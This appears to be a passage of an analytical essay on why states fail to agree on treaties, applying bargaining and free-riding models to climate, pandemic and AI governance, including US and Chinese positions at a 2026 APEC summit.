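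His model has two states and two possible deals. Both states prefer either deal to none, but each has a different favourite. Each holds out for its favourite, which leaves both worse off until one gives in. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Carrying out the chosen deal is then a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both states permanently stop cooperating if either cheats.

An agreement is easier to enforce when states are patient and can detect cheating quickly. Between two equally powerful states, a lopsided deal is harder to enforce than an even one, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to cheat.

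Patience has the opposite effect on bargaining. Better terms benefit the winner for as long as the deal lasts, so they are worth more to a state that values the future. Such a state also loses less by waiting, because it values an agreement next year almost as much as one today. Fearon gives an example in which the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and both governments discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the model's slowest outcome, they have about a 63 per cent chance of agreeing within a year, and the average wait is one year. By the same formula, the average wait is two years at a discount rate of 5 per cent and five years at 2 per cent.

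Making governments more patient could help them keep a treaty but delay its signature. Making them more concerned about the danger itself could bring the signature forward, because it increases their loss from having no agreement. In Fearon's example, doubling that loss for both states halves the average wait. The two changes may be hard to separate in practice, since a patient government is also likely to care more about a distant danger.

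Caring more about reaching an agreement can weaken a government's position in negotiations. Fearon treats the state that would lose less from having no agreement as the more powerful one. In the depth model, if talks over a treaty of depth 1 fail, A forgoes a gain of 5.5 and B a gain of only 1, so B can hold out for the terms it prefers.

States have no reason to bargain seriously over deals that could not be enforced. Researchers who study only serious negotiations may therefore underestimate the problem of enforcement, because governments seldom start such negotiations when they expect cheating to ruin the result. For example, the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere in 1963, when each could easily detect the other's tests. Serious talks on limiting missiles followed once each side could count the other's by satellite, and the main arguments were then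 over which missiles to count and how many each side could have.

Trade talks also fit Fearon's account. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the concessions that produced the 1967 agreement only when the US government's negotiating authority was about to expire. Until then, each side had reason to hope that the other would concede more.

The evidence for the effect of patience is weaker. Fearon points out that border disputes and civil wars, where settlements would last a long time, often drag on, while governments quickly reach short-lived agreements to stabilise currencies. But these cases differ in many other ways, and he accepts that it is hard to measure how much leaders discount the future.

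The result also depends partly on the assumption that only two deals are possible. If states can offer any compromise and know each other's preferences, the usual models predict immediate agreement. If they do not know each other's preferences, long delays are possible. In talks among many countries, a state that holds out also risks the others going ahead without it, and this risk may speed up agreement.

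### When there is nothing to agree on

Sometimes there is no agreement that would benefit both sides. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls a situation Deadlock when at least one state prefers mutual non-cooperation to mutual cooperation. If both superpowers would rather have an arms race than arms control, for example, better inspection will not produce a treaty. Oye advises researchers to consider Deadlock as an explanation for conflict before they ask why states missed a shared gain.

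The depth model has no Deadlock, because B gains from any agreement shallower than 2. But suppose that accepting any treaty, however weak, causes B a fixed political loss, for example because it must admit foreign inspectors. Without that loss, B can gain at most 1, so a fixed loss above 1 would make it refuse a treaty of any depth. A could still persuade B with a payment if A gains more than B loses. No payment would help if one state's gain is entirely the other's loss.

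Other situations are easy to mistake for Deadlock. If A's only proposal is a depth of 4, B will refuse, and an observer who sees only that refusal may conclude that no treaty is possible.

The early Cold War shows how hard it can be to diagnose why states fail to agree. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials in the 1950s preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could conceivably reach with the Soviet Union, which would be Deadlock. Fearon interprets the same period as a war of attrition. He cites a June 1955 memo in which Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. In Fearon's view, President Eisenhower and Dulles thought the arms race was costly but expected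 better terms if they waited.

If Evangelista is right, only a change in American priorities could have produced an agreement. On Fearon's view, the United States may have rejected terms that both sides preferred to an arms race because it hoped for something better. If a government lost hope of outlasting its rival and then accepted terms it had once refused, that would support Fearon's view. The officials who in 1946 expected a long American lead had a similar reason to wait.

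### What these models leave out

**Compromises that reduce the gain.** Urpelainen (2009), in *All or Nothing*, studies issues on which states cannot usefully meet in the middle, such as technical standards. The depth model does not cover these issues because it assumes that states can always compromise. Each country wants the others to adopt its own standard, but a blend of two standards may work worse than either. In one of his examples, a whole asset is worth 1 to a state, but half of it is worth only 0.25. Both states would then prefer a 50% chance of getting the whole asset to an equal split. Urpelainen uses this to explain why governments sometimes ask an international tribunal to pick a winner in a dispute. On such issues, moving part of the way towards a reluctant state may produce an agreement that every state accepts but that benefits none of them.

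**Uncertainty.** A does not know the greatest depth that B will accept, and B has reason to understate it. Fearon shows that holding out can then serve as evidence that a state does not badly need an agreement, because a state that did would be less able to wait. Governments are also uncertain about the danger. In the depth model, only the product of w and b affects what a state will accept, so a government that gives pandemics a weight of 0.6 but thinks safety rules would achieve a third as much will behave exactly like B. Nobody can tell from a refusal alone whether a government has different priorities or different beliefs. New research on laboratory accidents might persuade a government that doubts the rules' benefits, but would do less to persuade one that already accepts the evidence and cares more about growth.

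**Relative gains.** In the depth model, each state ignores how much the other gains, but rivals may not. Suppose B counts each unit by which A's gain exceeds its own as a loss of a quarter of a unit. The greatest depth B will accept then falls from 2 to about 0.9. If B counts each of those units as a loss of half a unit, it refuses every agreement.

Fearon argues that it makes sense for a state to worry about a rival gaining more from an agreement only if it fears that the rival will use the extra gains to threaten or exploit it later, and if the two cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of power. He found little evidence of such fears in trade disputes between the United States, Europe and Japan, where governments seemed mainly to be bargaining for better terms. Such fears are more plausible when an agreement affects military strength.

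Having no agreement can also become worse for states over time. In the model of *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), states arm to deter each other, but the cost of arming makes peace on existing terms less attractive, which creates a self-reinforcing security problem. The depth model does not capture this because it fixes the value of no agreement at zero.

**Divisions within states.** The models treat each state as a single actor with fixed preferences, which ignores the domestic contest over how much weight B gives to a risk. Fearon notes that leaders may find it very hard to make new offers because they have to build support at home for each one, so talks can stall even when many compromises are possible in principle. The weight can also change after governments sign a treaty. If one government gives pandemics a weight of 0.3 and accepts a depth of 3, and its successor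 lowers the weight to 0.2, the same treaty now produces a net loss of 3 for B, and the new government would be better off leaving.

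## Trading depth against participation in climate and pandemic treaties

Some governments often want a more demanding treaty than others will accept. Negotiators can weaken the obligation until everyone signs, as they did in the 1992 UN climate convention, which only encouraged states to stabilise their greenhouse gas emissions. They can go ahead without the reluctant states, as more than a hundred governments did in 1997 when they backed a ban on landmines without Russia, China or India. They can also let each state choose its own target, as in the Paris Agreement of 2015, or leave the most disputed terms to a later annex, as in the Pandemic Agreement of 2025.

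The evidence that fewer states join treaties that require more of them is weaker than it looks, partly because it is hard to tell how much a treaty really requires. Still, the belief is common, and it underlies these choices.

### What high compliance shows

States keep most of their treaty promises, and formal punishment is rare. By the mid-1990s some scholars had concluded that penalties matter little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it might only show that governments choose easy treaties. They imagine a school district that cuts its orchestras' rehearsals by 75 per cent and finds that they still make few mistakes, perhaps because they switched to easier music.

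Several arms treaties fit this explanation. The first Soviet-American agreement on strategic arms, in 1972, froze the number of intercontinental missile launchers at roughly its existing level. The second required fewer launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Both governments could comply and still carry out much of what they had already planned.

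Deeper treaties can be harder to keep because they may need more punishment to deter cheating. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which two countries would each charge a 100 per cent tariff without a treaty, and both return to high tariffs for a time if either cheats. In the model, two periods of punishment are enough to support a 5 per cent cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

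Downs's later article, *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), examined 50 environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration, five had vague provisions, and ten specified sanctions, fines or enforcement in domestic law. He and his colleagues scored each agreement's depth by how much its members' behaviour had changed since they signed it. The correlation between depth and the strength of enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

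The correlation is strong, but it does not show that penalties made the treaties deep. The depth score includes changes that governments would have made anyway. A demanding treaty that everyone ignores also scores as shallow. If penalties improve compliance, then, treaties with penalties will score as deeper even when they require no more than the others. Downs himself called the measure crude.

The climate talks offer some further support. The Kyoto Protocol replaced the convention's loose aim with binding limits for certain developed countries. Crossen (2003), in *Multilateral Environmental Agreements and the Compliance Continuum*, points out that governments then wanted a credible way to make one another comply, even though compliance with other environmental treaties was already high.

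### The case against penalties

Downs and colleagues were criticising the managerial school. Two of its leading members, Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, argued that states seldom break treaties deliberately. They thought violations more often resulted from unclear wording, a government's lack of money or staff, or social and economic changes that took longer than expected. They therefore argued that clearer rules, technical help and open reporting would do more good than sanctions. They also doubted that sanctions were legitimate, because only major powers can impose them alone and because sanctions work best against weak countries.

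The rarity of sanctions doesn't settle this debate, because sanctions might be rare either because they are useless or because the threat alone is usually enough. Downs also argues that governments sometimes write vague rules on purpose, to get credit for an agreement they could not otherwise have reached. Governments should be able to clear up accidental vagueness easily once a dispute begins, but if the vague wording covers a real disagreement, the disagreement will return.

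Both the managerial school and its critics cite the regulation of oil tankers as support for their view. Between 1954 and 1978, governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged at least three times the legal limit. Governments then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which officials could check in port. Almost every owner complied, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. The managerial school credits better rules and more openness. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the new rule made violations both easy to see and expensive, we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

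The two schools may be closer than they appear. Crossen cites the legal scholar Kyle Danish, who argued that the Chayeses' system also relies on enforcement, since a state that breaks its promises loses its reputation. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

The managerial remedies are more useful to a government that wants to comply but cannot than to one that has the means to comply but would rather use them for something else.

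### Why countries stay out of treaties they want

Penalties for breaking a treaty do not affect a country that never joins. In a 1994 paper, the economist Scott Barrett modeled which environmental treaties can survive when countries are free to join or leave. He called an agreement self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through an example of the model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. Each country's net benefit is:

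net benefit = 10 × total cuts in pollution − 0.125 × (own cuts)²

Every country benefits from all emissions cuts but pays only for its own. A country outside the treaty considers only its own benefit and cuts 40 units. Members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, so each member cuts more as the group grows.

| Number of members | Cuts by each member | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total net benefit |
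|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When the treaty has two members, an outsider's net benefit is 4,600. Joining as the third member would give it the same amount, and the model assumes that it joins. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining but already gets 6,200 outside, so the treaty stops at three. Those three countries achieve only about 12 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. All ten would be far better off in a treaty that included everyone, but any one of them could then raise its net benefit from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving.

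When a country leaves a climate treaty, the remaining members cut their emissions by less, because they have one fewer member's interests to consider. This punishes the country that left, but the others have no reason to punish it further by cutting even less, since that would hurt them too. In a large group, the punishment is too small to stop any country from leaving.

The number three depends on the assumed costs and benefits. Under other assumptions, almost every country may join, but mainly when a treaty adds little to what countries would do alone. The FAO illustrates this with a related model in which rich countries pay poor ones to protect biological diversity. When conservation is very cheap, as many as 71 rich countries can sustain full cooperation, but a group of 20 gains only 0.02 from cooperating. When conservation costs a thousand times as much, the same group would gain about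 1,823 from full cooperation, but at most three countries can sustain it.

Barrett's result requires several assumptions:

- The countries are identical, and there is only one treaty.
- Members always keep their promises and choose what is best for their group.
- Outsiders assume that their own choices will not change what others do.
- Members cannot penalise outsiders through trade or pay them to join.
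- Each further cut costs more than the last, and these increases do not get smaller. If they do, much larger treaties can survive.

The countries in the model are identical and so have the same priorities, yet free-riding alone makes participation collapse. Low membership in a real treaty therefore does not show that governments had different priorities.

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, used a similar model to assess the dispute over penalties. He argued that the Chayeses considered compliance but not free-riding, while Downs and colleagues treated the two as one problem. In his main model, the worst a member can do by cheating is to behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can stop countries from leaving can also stop them from cheating. But even if every state kept its promises, states could still free-ride by not joining.

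The Kyoto Protocol had a committee with a branch for enforcing members' obligations but, as Barrett observed, nothing to deter countries from staying out. In 2011 Canada, whose emissions were far above its Kyoto target, announced that it would withdraw.

### Does more depth mean fewer members?

Suppose three countries of equal size would accept emission cuts of at most 30, 30 and 5 per cent. If the treaty must set the same target for everyone, all three can agree on 5 per cent, or the first two can agree on 30 per cent without the third. The average cut across all three is 5 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second. If each country can have its own target, all three can join and the average cut is almost 22 per cent.

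*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004) shows formally that, for a broad class of problems, the trade-off between depth and participation comes from assuming that all members must adopt the same policy. If members can adopt different policies, admitting a reluctant state need not weaken the others' policies.

In the example, however, the first two countries must still be willing to cut by 30 per cent when the third cuts by only 5. They may refuse if their industries compete with the third country's, or if their voters think the arrangement unfair. The United States objected to Kyoto's lack of targets for developing countries partly for these reasons. Separate obligations also help little when the benefit comes from everyone following the same rule, as with a technical standard.

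Depth also has several parts, which may affect membership differently. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues examined them separately in environmental treaties in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (2013). Fewer countries joined treaties with more specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not reduce membership. Treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more members, and those with dispute settlement procedures also tended to attract more. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that negotiators need not always weaken a global treaty to get more countries to join.

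That conclusion is plausible for assistance, which gives a poorer country an immediate reason to join. The result for enforcement is harder to interpret. Governments may not mind a penalty clause if they expect nobody to use it, or if the treaty requires so little that they will never break it.

Spilker and Koubi, two of the researchers on Bernauer's team, reached a less encouraging result when they studied how 162 countries responded to 220 environmental agreements between 1950 and 2000. Countries were less likely to ratify treaties with a "hard" legal design, and less likely to ratify when their constitutions required approval by more than a simple majority of the legislature. The results may differ partly because Spilker and Koubi grouped several features together as "hard", so a deterrent effect from precise obligations could hide a neutral or positive effect from another feature.

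In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that the trade-off between depth and participation affects the first trade agreement among a large group of states, because their preferences differ most at that stage. They expect no such trade-off in later agreements.

Together, these studies do not support a general rule that deeper treaties have fewer members. Negotiators have the best chance of avoiding the trade-off when states can accept different obligations and receive help in meeting them. Precise obligations seem to deter some countries from joining, but a treaty without such obligations may achieve little.

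### Starting with a small group

If a few governments are ready for a deep agreement, they can make one and admit others later. The opposite approach is to bring almost every country into a loose agreement, take decisions by near-unanimity and impose no penalties. Its supporters hope that governments will gradually want a deeper agreement as they talk and share information.

Downs and his colleagues compared the two approaches using the same 50 environmental agreements. Fourteen began as broad, loose agreements, and seven began with fewer members and much stronger enforcement. The typical agreement that started small was 53 per cent deeper than the typical broad one, and a significant difference remained after they allowed for the number of members. Nearly a third of the broad agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The agreements that started small also increased their membership by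 an average of 308 per cent, which would take a group of five to about 20.

These figures weaken the claim that strong enforcement permanently drives countries away, but seven agreements are too few to show that starting small works better. Governments may also have started small on problems that a few countries could solve and aimed for broad membership on harder ones.

France and Germany began European integration without Britain. Downs suggests that integration might have been much slower if they had waited for an agreement that Britain found unthreatening. The founding members could also gain a good deal from trading with one another while they waited for others to join. Many supporters of the landmine ban could likewise benefit before others joined, because landmines were a serious problem inside their own countries. But developing countries without missile defence programmes would gain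 almost nothing by agreeing to ban missile defence research.

Looser commitments may also help a treaty grow over time. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models a treaty whose members cooperate only partly, and shows that its membership can start small and become large. Negotiators in the model choose between a deep, long-lasting agreement with few members and a shallow, shorter-lived one with many.

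### The Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement comes close to giving each country its own obligation. Governments must submit a climate pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. They choose the target themselves and have no legal duty to meet it. A committee reviews compliance but cannot punish countries.

Domestic politics influenced the design of the Paris Agreement. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation found that the draft said developed countries "shall" set economy-wide targets for cutting emissions. That word could have made the targets legally binding, and the treaty might then have needed approval from the US Senate. Negotiators changed "shall" to "should", and President Obama joined the agreement without a Senate vote.

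Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, including China and India, which had no binding targets under Kyoto. But countries' combined pledges fall short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments fully carried out their pledges, and by about 2.8°C under existing policies. New pledges for 2035 were due in February 2025, but by the end of September only 60 parties, responsible for 63 per cent of emissions, had submitted or announced one. Many others followed later in the year.

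The depth of the agreement is hard to judge because nobody knows what governments would have done without it. Forecasts of warming have fallen from the 3 to 3.5°C expected when governments adopted it. But solar power and batteries have also become much cheaper since then, which would have reduced emissions under any treaty. A government can also pledge what it already plans to do, so even perfect compliance could be weak evidence of deep cooperation, as Downs and colleagues warned.

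The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, even though the agreement's obligations are weak. It left in November 2020, rejoined three months later under President Biden, and left again on 27 January 2026 under President Trump. That month his administration also announced that it would withdraw the country from the 1992 climate convention. Almost all other countries remain in the Paris Agreement.

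A change in the government's priorities explains the American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement better than ordinary free-riding does. Trump promised to expand fossil fuel production and presented leaving as a benefit to voters. If the United States had only wanted to avoid the cost of cutting emissions, it could have saved most of it by staying in and submitting a weaker pledge. The agreement was designed so that a president could join without the Senate's consent, which also made it easier for Trump to leave.

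### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in the World Health Organization (WHO) after COVID-19 showed how badly prepared they were. They all wanted to stop the next pandemic early, but they disagreed about what each should provide. Richer countries, where most large drug companies are based, wanted quick access to samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. Poorer countries, where many outbreaks begin, wanted a guaranteed share of the resulting vaccines and the technology to make their own.

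This dispute began before COVID-19. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the WHO, complaining that foreign companies would use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. During COVID-19, rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses, which gave poorer governments another reason to want firm commitments.

The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. In a committee vote the day before, 124 countries supported it, none opposed it and 11 abstained. The United States had pulled out of the talks, and it left the WHO in January 2026.

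Negotiators reached this result partly by weakening the text. Under the agreement, companies share technology on terms they accept willingly, and governments are not required to force them. Negotiators also left the exchange of samples for vaccines to a later annex on access and benefit-sharing. The main text does provide that, in a pandemic, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce. They would donate at least half of that amount and sell the rest at affordable prices.

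The annex has to settle how this would work, including which companies must take part and what they must promise before they receive samples or genetic data. The Assembly asked negotiators to finish it for its May 2026 meeting, and the same disagreements continued in that year's talks. Many poorer countries wanted users to sign binding contracts before receiving the material. Several richer countries worried that this would slow research and discourage companies from taking part.

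Postponing the dispute let governments secure the parts they already agreed on, such as closer surveillance of diseases in animals. But the 2025 vote did not commit any government to anything in a new pandemic. Countries cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex, and 60 of them must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

Each side in this dispute wanted something that the other controlled, and they disagreed about the terms of the exchange. Free-riding explains little of the dispute, because neither side was content to let the other go ahead without it. Distrust made the disagreement worse, because a government that shares a virus sample cannot take it back, while the vaccines it expects in return may arrive months later, when rich countries want them for their own citizens.

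## What governments want from AI and what they have agreed so far

As of late 2026, no treaty limits how capable an AI system may become. Governments have instead published national AI plans and signed joint declarations. Most of the plans concern growth and technological leadership over the next few years, though several also acknowledge longer-term dangers.

### National aims

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House described a race for global dominance in AI. It promised to speed up data centre construction, remove regulations that slow companies down, and export American chips and models to allies. It also planned to test whether frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, could help hackers or makers of biological and chemical weapons. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government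 up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The order concentrates on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy.

China's published targets focus more on using AI than on inventing it. In August 2025 its State Council called for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027. According to *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026), Washington measures AI leadership by computing scale, market value and test scores, while Beijing measures it by how widely its industries and public services use the technology. In a September 2025 safety framework, Chinese officials listed loss of human control among AI's risks. They want the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and also want a forum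 of their own. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to the state news agency report *Riding the wave of innovation* (Xiong, 2026).

The European Union has gone furthest in writing long-term danger into law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the accompanying code of practice names loss of control as one of them. But the European Commission also wants large new data centres and faster growth. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, argues that Europe is shifting from safety towards "competitiveness" because of industry pressure, fear of an American backlash and worry about growth.

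Britain has moved in a similar direction. Its AI Security Institute studies loss of control and other dangers, but the government's January 2025 plan was mainly about growth and aimed to expand public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Wilkinson and colleagues note that the government promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

India put "innovation over restraint" among the principles of its AI guidelines in November 2025. It listed loss of control as a risk but saw no immediate need for a new AI law. African governments, meeting in Kigali in April 2025, called for a $60 billion fund to pay for computing, skills and local companies. Many developing countries depend on the United States or China for advanced AI, so they worry more about being shut out of the technology than about its most extreme dangers.

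| Government | Near-term aim | Long-term concern | Preferred forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Keep its lead and export American AI | Cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Its own institutions and deals with chosen partners |
| China | Use AI throughout the economy and reduce dependence on foreign chips | Misuse and loss of human control | The UN and its own new organisation |
| European Union | Growth and more computing capacity of its own | Systemic risks, including loss of control | Its own law, and international standards |
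| United Kingdom | Investment and close ties with the United States | National security risks, including loss of control | Technical cooperation between government institutes |
| India | Affordable computing and wide public use | Names loss of control, but stresses present harms | The UN, the G20 and the AI summits |
| African Union members | Finance, computing, data and skills | Dependence and exclusion more than catastrophe | The African Union and the UN |

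Some of these aims are compatible. African governments want computing power, and the United States wants to sell it. The American and Chinese aims are harder to reconcile because each government wants to be ahead of the other, or at least not behind.

### Trump and Xi at the APEC summit

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose members include the United States and China, met in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026. Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI" (superintelligence, his preferred term for AI). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful managing, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

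Xi also talked about AI at the summit mainly as a source of growth. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), he told business leaders that cooperation on AI could help turn innovation into growth. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (2026), he called the digital economy and AI "engines of innovation-driven growth" and encouraged members to apply AI broadly. He raised safety in a separate meeting with Trump, where he asked the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure that it always remained under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026).

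Both leaders therefore promoted AI as a source of prosperity and acknowledged that it was dangerous, but they disagreed about whether countries should write rules for it together. Each position suits its government's near-term aims. The United States would lose more from international limits while it leads, and China would benefit from shared rules and open exchange while it has trouble buying the best chips. Xi's concern may still be sincere, but calling for cooperation is easy. An offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence of how highly he ranks safety.

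The Trump administration accepts some international agreements on AI. Four days before the speech, it signed a declaration with nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, on protecting sensitive technologies and supply chains, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The same week, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. It seems willing to join agreements that protect the American lead, but not ones that would restrain American developers.

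APEC's discussions sounded more harmonious. AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026) reports that two days before Trump spoke, the Chinese diplomat chairing APEC's senior officials' meetings announced an "important consensus" on AI and a shared focus on safe deployment. The United States could take part in that consensus and still reject global regulation because APEC's agreements are not binding.

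The two presidents had already agreed in September to set up a safety channel, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. After the Shenzhen meeting, the US Treasury Secretary described an unwritten understanding that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that China's official account of the November meeting described no specific safety mechanism.

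### The case that priorities diverge

Wilkinson and colleagues find a "fundamental misalignment" among the main players in frontier AI and doubt that better summits or clearer principles can fix it. In their account, the United States has no reason to constrain its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and at present it would rather not regulate them at all. China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Smaller powers fear losing access to the technology, so they are less willing to accept strict rules. Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a crisis.

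This diagnosis combines several causes of failure. In this account, the American position is a matter of priorities. China refuses inspection at least as much out of distrust, since a government that shows its models to a rival may lose its secrets. Smaller countries are reluctant partly because they depend on the United States and China. A treaty that solved the inspection problem would help with China's objection but would not address the American one.

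Leicht is more pessimistic. In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, he argues that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to propose terms the others could accept. The United States needs little from other countries on AI policy. Any country that supported a Chinese proposal would look suspect in Washington, and few want to risk their access to American chips and models. Middle powers have little leverage or expertise, and the leading countries may suspect them of wanting rules only to slow the leaders down while they catch up.

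Leicht's point about the United States depends on where the danger comes from. The US government can make American companies test their models, but it cannot pass a law that stops a foreign company from losing control of one. If American officials came to fear that, they would need other governments' help. Leicht also says the United States might want concessions on other matters, such as manufacturing, military bases or export controls. His argument is therefore stronger against a treaty on AI alone than against a bargain that includes those issues.

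### The case that they converge

Turbov, of the Bennett School of Public Policy at Cambridge, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. He and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies, including the UN, NATO, APEC, the African Union and the G20, covering a decade of work on AI. They found that these bodies had arrived at similar goals, such as accountable algorithms, data protection, help for workers, and the use of AI in health and climate policy, and differed mainly on methods. The researchers had expected to find the world splitting into camps.

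Turbov's main example is transparency. APEC economies want human officials to keep the final authority over decisions. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) wants people to know when AI affects a decision about them, and the African Union wants explanations that make sense in local terms. The G20 relies on shared principles that each country can apply in its own way. Turbov considers these approaches functionally equivalent, because each allows people to examine and challenge an AI system's decisions. He argues that countries could recognise one another's rules without adopting identical ones.

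That would make cooperation easier where methods are interchangeable. But some approaches may protect people more than others. Telling someone that AI rejected her loan application, for example, does not give her an official to appeal to.

The study also cannot settle whether governments' priorities diverge, for two reasons. International bodies often need their members' consent to publish a joint position, so their documents tend to cover what members already agree on and omit their disputes. Most of the shared goals also do not require a leading country to give up its lead, so governments could agree on all of them and still disagree completely about limiting frontier AI.

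The Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank, looked more directly at extreme dangers. GCSP describes its finding that policymakers in very different political systems keep returning to four risks:

- AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or nuclear command systems
- help with making biological or chemical weapons
- manipulation of people on a very large scale
- highly autonomous systems that their operators cannot predict or control.

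The EU's code of practice covers the same four areas, which supports the finding. The article also reports growing agreement on practical measures. South Korean and Chinese rules identify the most advanced models by the amount of computing used to train them, with similar thresholds of around 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic calculations. An American bill drafted in June 2026 would set a comparable threshold. Governments in several regions also want developers to test models before release and to report serious incidents.

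The article, which advocates a global compact, calls the fourth risk, loss of control, the most debated. Loss of control is also the risk that would most clearly justify limiting frontier AI itself, because governments that fear only terrorists could keep building more powerful models and restrict who may use them.

### Why both findings can be true

Governments can list the same goals but rank them differently. In the earlier model of laboratory safety, both states could truthfully list pandemic prevention as a priority, and a researcher comparing their lists would find complete agreement. But state B, which gave the risk less weight, would still refuse a treaty as strict as the one state A wanted.

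The United States, the EU and China all have policies or standards that favour testing AI models before release, but they differ on how much delay and cost they would impose on companies to get it. The American scheme is voluntary and limits government access to 30 days, while the EU imposes legal duties on developers of the most capable models.

When governments state similar priorities, negotiators therefore know which subjects they can raise, and agreement on measures that require little sacrifice becomes more likely. To find out how far governments would go, researchers need to look at what those governments have given up. A country that delays a profitable model because of a shared risk has shown more about its priorities than one that signs a declaration about that risk. But a government that refuses to make such a sacrifice may do so because it distrusts other governments, not because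 it gives the risk low priority.

### Different goals or different beliefs?

Governments may also disagree because they have different expectations of AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. Followers of the "dominance doctrine" expect superintelligence soon and think that whoever builds it first will be able to control it and could overpower everyone else. Followers of the "extinction doctrine" also expect it soon but think humans will lose control of it. Followers of the "replacement doctrine" expect AI to do much of the work people do now without overturning the balance of power or threatening human survival.

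The three groups may want the same future and still recommend opposite policies. Suppose a government assigns a value of 50 to winning an AI race, −1,000 to losing control of AI, and 0 to a treaty that stops the race. For simplicity, assume that it will win if it races and AI stays under control.

Suppose a government values winning the AI race at 50 and losing control of AI at −1,000. If it thinks the chance of losing control is 1 per cent, racing is worth 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 39.5, and it will race. If it thinks the chance is 10 per cent, racing is worth 45 − 100, or −55, and it will prefer a treaty, even though its goals are the same. Another government that accepts the 10 per cent figure but values winning at 200 will still race, because racing is worth 180 − 100, or 80. It races because it values winning more, not because it thinks the risk is lower.

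The public statements of real governments seldom allow such a clean separation. Trump called AI the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution, so he does not seem to think it unimportant when he rejects global rules. His remark that AI is almost completely good suggests that he thinks the danger is small, but he also values the American lead highly, and either could explain his position. India's and Africa's focus on access might mean that they expect slower progress, or that they have little influence over frontier models and would rather work on something they can change.

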